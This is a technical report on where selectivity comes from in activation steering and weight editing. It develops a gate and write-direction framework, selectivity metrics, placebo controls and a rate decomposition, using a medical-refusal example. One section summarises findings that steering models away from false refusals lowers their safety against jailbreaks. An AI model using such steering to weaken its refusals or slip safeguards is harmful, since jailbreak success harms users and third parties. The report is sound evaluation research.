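# Selection rule and write direction: finding the source of selectivity in activation steering and model editing

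## What steering and editing change, and why their selectivity is ambiguous

Activation steering and model editing change how a trained language model behaves without retraining it from scratch. Steering alters the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, while editing alters the stored weights used to compute them. Developers use both to make a model refuse certain requests, stop a recurring behavior or give a new answer to a factual question, and they usually want the change to affect only some inputs. Each intervention has a selection rule, which determines which inputs or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) change, and a write direction, which determines what the change adds to the model's internal state.

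Suppose a developer wants a chat assistant to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. She extracts a vector, installs it and tests the assistant, which now refuses 80 of 100 medical questions and 5 of 100 questions about cooking, law and travel. It refused none of these questions before. The intervention is selective, but she can't tell from the refusal rates whether the selectivity comes from the selection rule, the write direction or something else in the model.

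### Activations, probes, vectors and weights

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector for every token, called the activation and written h. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads the current vector through a linear projection and adds its own output back. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an experimenter can add her own vector, and later layers will process it as they would another layer's output.

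A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a question is medical. A linear probe computes the inner product u·h and compares this score with a threshold. If the score also sets how strongly an intervention acts, u is the intervention's read direction.

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the weights stay as they are. A popular recipe for the vector subtracts one average from another. For refusal, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it as

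r = E[h | prompts the model refuses] − E[h | matched prompts it should answer].

The two groups of questions need to be matched. If the developer subtracts the average activation for answered cooking questions from the average for refused medical questions, the groups differ in topic as well as outcome, and the vector will probably reflect both differences.

A weight edit changes the matrices that layers multiply activations by, often to replace a fact. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of teaching a model that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister. The edit should change the answers to paraphrases and to the question of which country Johnson leads, and nothing else. The paper calls the set of inputs the edit should affect its scope. Inputs in that set are in-scope, and all others are out-of-scope. Hard out-of-scope inputs resemble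 the target. For the medical assistant, a question about sterilising jam jars would be one.

### The general form

One formula covers these interventions:

h′ = h + g(x) · α · v

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h′ is the altered activation. The write direction v has length one, so it sets only the direction of the push, while the number α sets its length and sign. The selection rule g(x) depends on the input x and the token position. A value of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, 1 applies the full push, and values in between apply part of it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), by contrast, the vectors keep the length the subtraction gave them, so the same α produces a stronger push for some concepts than for others.

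Plain steering sets g = 1 everywhere. In a typical example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds αv, where v is a unit vector, at layer 40 and every token position, whatever the prompt. Small implementation choices can still introduce a selection rule. *Steering Awareness* adds its vector only at the last token of the prompt, so g is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, regardless of topic. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) multiplies the vector by the length of the current activation, so the size of the push varies between inputs even without an explicit gate. If medical questions produced longer activations, they would receive a larger push.

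Conditional steering computes g while the model runs. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) writes it in almost the same form as above, with a gate between 0 and 1, and notes that g = 1 recovers plain steering. For the medical assistant, the gate could be a threshold on the probe for medical topics. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gate for health consultations.

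The selection rule is harder to see in a weight edit. A linear layer computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a constant vector. Replacing W with W + ΔW changes the output by ΔW·h, which depends on h. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to weights and constants as shifting the output by m(ΔW·h + Δb), where m is a scaling factor, and a steering vector as shifting it by the constant mΔb alone. A weight edit therefore acts strongly on activations that ΔW stretches and not at all on those that it maps to zero (in the simplest edits, g is the inner product u·h). This selection rule is implicit in ΔW and the activations that medical and other questions produce.

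*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small changes, altering the weights of a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that transforms each token separately) has the same form as altering the activation that enters it, apart from one term that comes from the block's output matrix. The paper defines an ideal shift as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. An experimenter can compute this difference for each input to observe the rule that an edit follows, even though the edit's author never stated one.

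The formula, with one number g and one vector v, only approximates some interventions. Most weight edits change both the direction and the length of the shift from input to input. Fereidouni and colleagues deliberately do something similar, using an additional gate that switches single coordinates of the vector on and off according to the current activation. In such cases, the boundary between selection rule and write direction is partly a matter of convention.

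Researchers have no standard vocabulary for the two parts. Lee and colleagues call them a condition vector and a behaviour vector. Mitchell and colleagues use a "scope classifier" to decide when a prediction should change and a "counterfactual model" to decide how, and they observe that other editors try to solve both problems implicitly in the weights. *IDEEA* (2026) calls plain steering "input-independent". Other researchers use "keys" and "values" for edits, and "decoder directions" for sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many separate features. This report replaces all of these with the following terms.

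| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Selection rule, g(x) | Whatever determines which inputs or tokens an intervention changes, and by how much |
| Gate | A selection rule that a program computes explicitly while the model runs |
| Write direction, v | The unit vector that the intervention adds to or removes from the activation |
| Read direction, u | The vector whose inner product with the activation sets how strongly the intervention acts |
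| Dose | The amount of intervention, in vector length, share of tokens changed, or disturbance of the output distribution |
| Placebo direction | A direction without the intended content, written at the same places and in the same dose |
| Dose-matched gate | A control gate that fires as often as the real one, without the real one's information |
| Selectivity gap | Mean effect on in-scope inputs minus mean effect on out-of-scope inputs |

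### Three explanations of the same result

The medical assistant has a selectivity gap of 75 percentage points. To see where it could come from, let R(h) be the model's tendency to refuse, for example the log-odds of a refusal, as a function of the activation. For a small push,

R(h′) − R(h) ≈ g(x) · α · (∇R(h) · v),

where the gradient ∇R(h) lists how sensitive refusal is to each entry of h. Medical and other questions can differ in g, in the inner product with v, or in something that this approximation leaves out.

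The rule may fire only on medical questions. Then g is near 1 for them and near 0 for the rest, and v could be an ordinary refusal vector that would make the assistant refuse any question it was applied to. Lee and colleagues observed this indiscriminate refusal when they applied a plain refusal vector to a small Qwen model without the condition. The model declined to name two countries that use the euro. This explanation is possible for a gate or a weight edit, but not for plain steering, which pushes equally on every input.

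Alternatively, every input may receive the same push, but the rest of the network turns it into a refusal only for medical questions. This is quite possible because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, a fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the same vector can work on some inputs and have a weaker, absent or even reversed effect on others. The assistant might already be cautious about health, so a modest push towards refusal would be enough to make it refuse medical questions but not questions about recipes.

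The remaining possibility is that any push of that size would cause refusals on medical questions. The model's answers to them might be easily disrupted, with refusal as the fallback. A placebo direction would then produce much the same 80 refusals. The approximation above cannot account for this, because it gives pushes along v and −v opposite effects. The dose would have to be large enough for the approximation to fail, and steering doses can be that large. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that random steering vectors almost surely move activations off the set that natural prompts can produce. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of coherent output under strong steering mainly to such departures.

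Results with random directions are mixed. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random vectors caused no clear systematic change in how often the model abstained, though this control used only one generation run. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of the outcome under study by 6.58 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.81 at strength 32. The intended vector had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 23.70 points relative to the random one at strength 16. One random direction is weak evidence about random directions in general, but it shows that "no effect" is a poor default assumption. The explanations can also combine, so the 75 points may have more than one source.

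### What depends on the answer

In practice, the source of selectivity determines which part a developer should improve. If a gate does the selecting, she can reduce her five wrongful refusals by retraining the probe on questions that merely sound medical, and a new vector would gain her little. If the direction does the selecting, she would gain more from a new vector than from retraining the probe. *VERS* (2026) shows that a plausible gate can fail to improve results. Its intervention shortens a reasoning model's working by steering it away from doubt, with a probe deciding when to hold back so that useful doubt survives. The probe gate and random skipping held back at nearly the same rate (27.8% and 28.2%), but the gate gave lower accuracy (86.75% against 87.75%) and saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%), even though it preserved twice as many productive episodes of doubt.

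The explanations also make different predictions about new conditions. A selective gate should keep its selectivity when the developer swaps the refusal vector for one that makes the assistant answer in French, and it should fail wherever the probe fails, perhaps on medical questions in slang. Selectivity that comes from the direction would probably disappear after that swap, and selectivity that comes from fragility should shrink as the dose falls. A direction that clearly matters in one model may not matter in another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while four comparison vectors of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. The study's other model did not show the same specificity.

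Finally, the source of selectivity limits what anyone can claim about the vector. If a direction v produces refusals only on medical questions, it may represent "refuse medical questions". But if a gate did the selecting, v may represent refusal in general, and if any push would have had the same effect, v may represent nothing relevant. Even a direction that is the source of the selectivity need not be the only representation of the concept. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers refusal may be one of several structures that could do so. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports this, reporting that several distinct directions gave comparable control over safety refusals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two nearly disjoint vectors produced the same refusal opening.

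A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that its direction is a good one to write. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two probes from the same layer that predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 for risk calibration and 0.792 for eagerness to use tools). Only steering along the tool-use direction changed behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap within a single truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, while removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%. Probe design can narrow the gap. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large downstream effect made them much better for steering and lowered their median accuracy only from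 93.8% to 90.4%. So the developer's probe may recognise medical questions very well and still supply a poor vector for refusing them.

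## How selectivity is measured

An effect is the change in some behaviour relative to the unmodified model. The medical assistant's selectivity gap is the difference between its effect on medical questions, 80 percentage points, and its effect on other questions, 5 points, which gives 75 points. The developer could also take the ratio of the two effects, compare them on the log-odds scale or, if there is a gate, count the gate's mistakes. These measures can rank two interventions differently by selectivity, and most of them do not separate the contribution of the selection rule from that of the write direction.

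### The gap and its alternatives

The gap is in familiar units, but it doesn't show the size of either effect it compares. An assistant that refuses 80 medical questions and 5 others has a gap of 75. An assistant that refuses 95 medical questions and 20 others has the same gap, but four times as many wrongful refusals.

The ratio of effects is 80/5 = 16. An intervention that caused refusals on 8% of medical questions and 0.5% of other questions would also score 16, even though it rarely caused the intended refusals. Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. Five refusals in 100 questions are statistically compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 11.3%, so the assistant's ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 49.

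The log-odds of a probability p is L = ln(p/(1 − p)). It equals 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The interaction on this scale is

I = (L after − L before, in scope) − (L after − L before, out of scope).

If an intervention adds the same log-odds of refusal to every input, the interaction I is zero. For a small push, I is the difference between the two groups in g(x) · α · (∇R(h) · v), because R is a log-odds. However, the interaction doesn't measure how much a change matters in practice. Raising a refusal rate from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 91%.

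A gate's accuracy can also be measured separately. Its hit rate is the share of in-scope inputs on which it fires, and its false-alarm rate is the same share for out-of-scope inputs. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random in-scope input gets a higher gate score than a random out-of-scope input. It summarises all possible thresholds, while a deployed gate uses only one. It also doesn't depend on how common each kind of input is. If 1 question in 100 is medical, a gate for medical questions with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate fires on more than five other questions for every medical question it catches. None of these measures shows whether the vector behind the gate has any effect.

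### Ceilings and floors

Percentages compress effects near 0% and 100%. Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the log-odds of some behaviour on every input. If the in-scope inputs showed the behaviour 50% of the time, the rate rises to 88%. If the out-of-scope inputs already showed it 98% of the time, the rate rises only to 99.7%. The selectivity gap is 36 percentage points and the ratio of effects is 22, even though the interaction on the log-odds scale is zero because the intervention shifted the log-odds equally on every input.

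A floor can have the same effect in the medical assistant example. Suppose the unsteered model refused 1% of medical questions and about 1 in 7,500 of the others. A uniform push of 6 on the log-odds scale would raise these rates to 80% and 5%, as the developer observed. Her earlier test doesn't rule this out, since a true rate of 1% yields no refusals in 100 questions more than a third of the time. Converting her counts to log-odds wouldn't help. The log-odds of zero refusals is minus infinity, and the usual fix of adding half a count to each cell would give an interaction of 4.2 even though the true interaction is zero. She needs the probabilities that the model assigns to refusing, or a much larger sample.

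Small tests that find a rate of zero are fairly common, and they can miss real effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that steering a Qwen model with one behaviour's vector left an untargeted behaviour at 0% at every layer and strength. Each condition had ten questions, with one greedy response per question (the model always chose its most likely next token). A test this small would probably miss an increase in the untargeted behaviour from 0.1% to 5%.

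An experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing out-of-scope inputs whose unsteered rate is close to that of the in-scope inputs, or by reversing the steering direction. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers a rate of 98% to 87%, which is much easier to detect than the 1.7-point rise from adding 2.

### Near misses

Questions about cooking, law and travel are an easy test for the medical assistant, because even a crude probe that fires on words such as "pain" and "sterilise" would pass. The developer learns more from near misses, which are non-medical prompts that resemble medical ones, such as the question about sterilising jam jars or a request for help with a novel about a surgeon. Near misses are just as important without a gate, because their activations resemble those of medical questions and the rest of the network is therefore more likely to respond to the push as it does for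 medical questions.

The closest near misses differ from the target in a single detail. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) took such pairs from NormBank, a dataset of social norms. One pair concerns cooking food on a boat, which the dataset labels taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. They added the same vector to both prompts, so no selection rule distinguished them. Across 1,532 pairs and four models, steering didn't make the models better at distinguishing the two contexts. Relative to random vectors, it lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by 1.48 percentage points in the original answer format and by 0.17 to 0.57 points in three others. Results in the original format varied by model, with Llama gaining 0.75 points and Mistral losing 3.01, but steering could shift answers strongly towards the target without distinguishing between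 contexts.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested out-of-scope inputs at several distances from the target. They steered models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering has general specificity if the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it still refuses requests that really are harmful, and robust specificity if it refuses them even with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around its safeguards.

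The comparison covered five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method used 256 training examples, plus 100 validation examples to set its strength. Most evaluations used 500 queries, while the jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a classifier, scored the harmfulness of the responses, and safety was one minus that score.

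The models mostly kept their general abilities, except that one method lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.62 to 0.33. On plain harmful requests, safety changed by −0.10 to +0.05 across the 20 combinations of model and method. When the requests included jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations, by 0.05 to 0.30. (The paper's "35%-55% drop" for the larger Llama model is relative to a baseline of 0.55.) Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern. When they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory, irrelevant text misled the models more often.

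Their explanation is that a jailbreak moves the activation of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests, where a push towards compliance has the intended effect. Plots of the Qwen model's activations support this. But the ceiling problem also contributes, because the unsteered models were much closer to perfect safety on plain requests than on jailbroken ones. Converting the average scores for the simplest method, a difference of means, to log-odds gives the following approximate changes.

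| Model | Safety, plain requests | Change in log-odds | Safety, jailbroken requests | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 → 0.93 | −0.9 | 0.55 → 0.27 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 → 0.86 | −0.2 | 0.60 → 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 → 0.87 | −1.0 | 0.92 → 0.77 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 → 0.96 | +0.7 | 0.60 → 0.44 | −0.6 |

In the larger Llama model, safety drops seven times as much on jailbroken requests as on plain ones in raw points, but only about a third more in log-odds. Steering seems to have weakened refusal on both kinds of request, with a smaller raw drop on plain ones because their safety started near the ceiling. A ceiling can't explain the Gemma results, where safety rose on plain requests and fell on jailbroken ones. For someone deploying the model, the raw drop matters in every case, because more jailbreaks succeed. But the Llama results are much weaker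 evidence that the vector distinguishes between the two kinds of request than the raw drops suggest.

### Comparing methods at equal in-scope effect

A weaker intervention causes fewer side effects because it does less. If the uniform push that produced refusals on 80% of medical questions and 5% of others is weakened until the assistant refuses 40% of medical questions, refusals elsewhere fall to just under 1%. The ratio of effects rises from 16 to about 46, while the gap falls from 75 points to 39. The weaker setting is therefore more selective by ratio but less selective by gap, even though both settings use the same vector.

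Selectivity can be compared by running each method at several strengths and measuring out-of-scope effects where the in-scope effects are equal. Using the same coefficient isn't enough, because it can produce different in-scope effects in different methods. *STR* (2026), which tries to reduce side effects by fitting vectors inside a trained replacement for part of the model, fixes the strength at two for all steered conditions. A reduction in side effects under this setup is informative only alongside the effect on the target.

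For each method, Goyal and Daumé instead chose the strength that maximised compliance with harmless-sounding requests minus compliance with harmful ones. In the larger Llama model, the method with the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks (0.19) raised compliance by only 0.04 on one set of harmless-sounding questions and lowered it by 0.21 on the other.

The smaller Llama model offers a fairer comparison because a linear probe's vector, a fine-tuned vector and partial orthogonalization all raised compliance on the first set by 0.28 or 0.29. On plain harmful requests, safety changed by −0.08, −0.07 and +0.01 respectively. Goyal and Daumé describe partial orthogonalization as removing from the false-refusal vector whatever it shares with the vector for true refusal, so its small advantage could come from a cleaner direction. On jailbreaks, safety fell by 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, so the advantage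 largely disappeared. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction, because partial orthogonalization deletes its vector from the activation, by an amount that varies with the input, while the other two methods add theirs.

### Whether the score follows the intended behaviour

All of these measures depend on the score tracking the behaviour in question. Researchers often score steering with multiple-choice questions, which alone cannot show whether a vector promotes an answer or the letter beside it. Gao and colleagues designed Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation to distinguish the two. They built vectors from NormBank prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vector, layer, position and strength fixed, and changed only what the letters meant.

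If A now means "expected" and C means "normal", a vector for "expected" should favour A, but a vector that encodes the letter instead of the meaning will still favour C. The table shows the average change in the target answer's log-likelihood minus the change for the answer the vector points away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Change following the old letters | Change following the meaning |
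|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Most of the effect stayed with the old letters under every reassignment, while the effect on the intended meaning ranged from moderate to slightly negative. To separate the influence of the letters from that of their place in the list, Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with digits. In all four models, the effect followed an identifier's alphabetical or numerical position (C, Z and 3 are each third) more than its row. The effect was much weaker with the new symbols, which suggests that much of it was tied to the original letters.

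The letter effect also came mostly from a small part of the vector. A component in directions that directly change the model's preference among the letters had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect, while the rest of the vector retained 1.0%. When the researchers extracted the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and its options, the letter effect almost disappeared, but the vector didn't follow the meaning either.

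These results don't hold everywhere. In the test that varied letters, symbols and rows together, Qwen followed meaning more than letters (2.20 against 1.55). It also followed meaning on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, while the other three models followed letters more. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, the average effect followed meaning more than letters under all five reassignments. Following letters is a common fault of vectors built this way, but averaging vectors from all six letter assignments reduced the dependence on letters in every model.

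*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests whether copying a whole activation from one multiple-choice prompt to another makes the model choose the first prompt's option. The model did so in 75.3% of 150 pairs when both prompts labelled their options with the original letters, but in only 7.3% when the receiving prompt used digits. The second rate is far below the 32% reached without any intervention, perhaps because the copied activation still favoured a letter.

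Letter-following can create a false selectivity gap. Suppose the developer tests medical questions with the options "A. refuse" and "B. answer", and other questions with free text. A vector that only favours the letter A will appear to increase refusals only on the medical questions. Using one answer format for both groups removes that difference, and reassigning the letters shows whether any effect on refusal remains. She should also check free-text answers, because results can differ between formats. Gao and colleagues retested published refusal vectors on two Llama-2 models and found large gains in multiple choice but no increase in refusals in open-ended answers (−0.13 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). Vectors that make a model agree with its user produced an increase only in open-ended answers.

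### Side effects on other behaviours

An intervention can be selective among inputs and still change much more than the intended behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects on three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered each model towards or away from about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model score the responses on 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The 96 prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a change in a behaviour is visible only where that behaviour can appear.

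Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the normal strength. One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. Many vectors made the model more elaborate or more terse, whatever their intended purpose.

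The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was measured, which explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size. The choice of steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours are apparently easy to change. Whether the measured behaviour increased or decreased depended on the pair of steered and measured behaviours, and swapping the two could reverse the sign. Steering one Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

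This asymmetry undermines the popular assumption that vectors with low cosine similarity won't interfere. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict effects with opposite signs. The best variant explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal.

Ong and colleagues propose a way to predict steering effects without steered outputs. They learn a linear map W from earlier to later activations on ordinary text, along with a probe r for each behaviour, and predict the effect of vector v as the inner product of Wv and r. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did nearly as well on its own top tenth (66% to 75%),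 and a paired comparison found no clear difference between the two. The new method was better at ranking side effects, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are far below the 0.79 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow. The scores may also be unreliable, since one author's blind ratings met the paper's own standard of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

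With a gate, the medical assistant would still show these side effects, but only on questions that trigger the gate. For example, if the refusal vector also makes the model terse, the model will give shorter answers to the medical questions it still answers.

### What the measures reveal about each part

Only the gate's hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC describe the selection rule by itself, because the developer can compute them without writing anything into the model. Tests that apply a vector with equal strength to every input, like those by Gao and colleagues and Ong and colleagues, provide evidence about the write direction. Because these tests hold the rule constant, differences in the vectors' effects must come from the vectors and the model's response to them.

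When the selection rule varies between inputs, the gap, the ratio and the log-odds interaction all depend on both the rule and the write direction. Separating their contributions to selectivity then requires replacing one while keeping the other. The same applies to locality tests for factual edits, which check that an edit leaves other facts unchanged.

| Measure | Selection rule | Write direction |
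|---|---|---|
| Gate's hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC | Yes | No |
| Gap, ratio or interaction, with a gate or weight edit | Not separately | Not separately |
| Log-odds interaction under an equal push on all inputs | No | Yes, mixed with the model's response |
| Effect relative to random vectors of equal length | No | Yes |
| Effect after reassigning answer labels | No | Yes, for what the vector favours |
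| Side effects under an equal push on all inputs | No | Yes, mixed with how easily each behaviour moves |
| Fluency and general benchmarks | No | No, only general damage |

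## What it means to credit the rule or the direction

Crediting the rule or the direction with an intervention's selectivity means claiming that the intervention would have been less selective with some other rule or vector. The amount of credit depends on which replacement the developer has in mind. Replacing her gate with one that never fires removes the whole effect, regardless of what the gate detected, while replacing it with one that fires equally often but at random removes only the part that depended on what the gate detected.

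### The factorial design

Four versions of the selection rule are useful to compare: the real gate, a dose-matched gate, a gate that is always on, and one that is always off. Pairing each with either the real direction or a placebo direction gives eight cells, but the two "off" cells are the same unsteered model, so only seven are distinct. The rule and the direction are easy to swap in methods that store them separately. For example, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) computes pairs of directions, where the inner product with one determines where the method intervenes and the other determines the correction.

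The table below shows the selectivity gap in each cell for a hypothetical intervention, tested on equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs. The real gate fires on 90% of in-scope inputs and 10% of out-of-scope inputs, so the dose-matched gate fires on 50% of both. On inputs where the gate fires, the real direction raises the refusal rate by 0.50 in scope and 0.40 out of scope, and the placebo direction raises it by 0.10 and 0.02.

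| Selection rule | Gap, real direction | Gap, placebo direction |
|---|---|---|
| Real gate | 0.410 | 0.088 |
| Dose-matched gate | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Always on | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

Each comparison between cells rules out some explanations and leaves others standing.

| Comparison | Difference in gap | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gate and off, real direction | 0.410 | Selectivity of the whole intervention | All three explanations |
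| Real gate and always on, real direction | 0.310 | Effect of gating | Whether the gate chose well or only fired less |
| Real gate and dose-matched gate, real direction | 0.360 | Value of the gate's information | Whether any push would have worked as well |
| Real and placebo direction, real gate | 0.322 | Value of the direction's content | Whether that content favours in-scope inputs or acts on all inputs alike |
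| Real and placebo direction, always on | 0.020 | Selectivity of the content without a rule | What the gate contributes |

The comparison with the always-on gate is the easiest one to read too much into, especially if the developer looks only at wrongful refusals. Her gate cuts the out-of-scope effect from 0.40 to 0.04, but a random gate with the same firing rate would cut it to 0.20. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from steering less often.

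Published experiments often fill only some of the cells. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) steers a small Qwen model to abstain on unsolvable maths problems, where it would otherwise make up an answer. Ungated steering also made the model give up on many problems it could solve. Steering only at tokens where a probe's output exceeded 0.5 greatly reduced this damage. Because this gate also reduced the total dose, the comparison doesn't show whether the probe's information mattered. The study also tested three directions under the same gate, and a combined direction worked best. This test ranks the directions, but it lacks a placebo because all three had relevant content.

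*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) replaced the selection rule and the written content one at a time. Its full method selects individual units of the activation and scales each by an adaptive amount, which gave a Gemma model an average accuracy of 83.96% on reasoning and maths questions. Selecting units at random lowered accuracy by 4.88 points, and using a fixed vector lowered it by 1.91. Without a result for both replacements together, we can't tell whether the losses add up, which would put accuracy at 77.17%. The larger loss from random selection doesn't establish that selection matters more than content, because the rule selects parts of the activation instead of inputs and the fixed vector is an ordinary steering vector.

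### The exact split

Let g(x) be 1 if the gate fires on input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let τ(x) be the effect of writing the vector on that input. The intervention's effect on the input is then g(x)·τ(x). Call the firing rates p_I in scope and p_O out of scope, and the mean effects when written τ_I and τ_O. If firing is unrelated to the size of the effect within each group, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the gap is

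G = p_I·τ_I − p_O·τ_O.

Now write each quantity as the midpoint of the two groups plus or minus half the difference between them. With mean(p) = (p_I + p_O)/2 and Δp = p_I − p_O, the firing rates are mean(p) ± Δp/2, and the effects are mean(τ) ± Δτ/2. Multiplying out gives the terms mean(p)·mean(τ) and Δp·Δτ/4 in both products, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

G = mean(p)·(τ_I − τ_O) + mean(τ)·(p_I − p_O).

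The term with τ_I − τ_O is the part of the gap due to differing effects, and the term with p_I − p_O is the part due to the rule. For the invented intervention, p_I = 0.9, p_O = 0.1, τ_I = 0.5 and τ_O = 0.4, so the gap is 0.45 − 0.04 = 0.41. Differing effects account for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of it, and the rule accounts for 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The dose-matched gate measures this split directly. It fires at the rate mean(p) in both groups, so its gap is mean(p)·(τ_I − τ_O), which is the 0.05 in the first table. Subtracting this from the real gate's gap leaves 0.36 for the rule. These figures assume that the two groups are the same size. If only 1 input in 100 is in scope, the same real gate fires on 10.8% of all inputs. A replacement gate matched to that rate has a gap of 0.011, which leaves 0.399 for the rule.

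Demographers have used the same formula since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". Two populations can have different death rates because people of the same age die at different rates, or because one population is older. Kitagawa's method weights the difference in age structure by the average of the two populations' death rates, and the difference in death rates by their average age structure. For steering, the populations are the in-scope and out-of-scope inputs, and the age groups are the inputs on which the gate fires and those on which it doesn't. The method is a special case of the regression-based decomposition that economists use to study wage gaps (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*).

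Kitagawa also offered a version with three components, in which the interaction has its own term. With the out-of-scope group as the baseline, the 0.41 consists of 0.32 for the difference in firing, 0.01 for the difference in effects, and 0.08 for the two differences occurring together. Averaging the weights assigns half of the 0.08 to each difference, though nothing about the model requires an even split. Weighting by the in-scope effect credits the rule with 0.40, while weighting by the out-of-scope effect credits it with 0.32.

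### Gates that pick responsive inputs

A gate may fire more often on the inputs that respond most strongly to the vector, even within one group. The mean effect in that group is then p·τ plus the covariance of firing and effect, so the general formula is

G = mean(p)·(τ_I − τ_O) + mean(τ)·(p_I − p_O) + C_I − C_O,

where C_I and C_O are the covariances of g(x) and τ(x) within each group. The developer can estimate τ_I from the always-on cell and C_I by subtracting p_I·τ_I from the in-scope effect under the real gate.

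C_O matters when the gate's false alarms fall on near misses. If 40% of the out-of-scope inputs in the example always respond to the vector and the other 60% never do, false alarms on a random tenth of all out-of-scope inputs cause an effect of 0.04. If those false alarms all fall on near misses that respond, the effect is 0.10. The covariance C_O is then 0.06, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.35, even though the gate's hit rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged.

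The developer could remove the covariances by defining τ as the mean effect on the inputs where the gate fired. The two-term formula would then always be exact, but it would distort the credit by attributing the gate's errors to the direction. In the near-miss case, τ_O would be 1.0 instead of 0.4, so the formula would assign −0.25 to differing effects and 0.60 to the rule.

### Why the split still needs a placebo

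The formula uses τ regardless of what produced it. If any push of the same size would cause the same refusals, the formula still assigns 0.36 to the rule and 0.05 to differing effects, even though the vector's content contributes nothing. To measure the content's contribution, the developer can subtract the placebo's effect from the real direction's effect in each group. In the example, this leaves a content effect of 0.40 in scope and 0.38 out of scope. Applying the formula separately to the content and placebo effects divides the gap into four parts.

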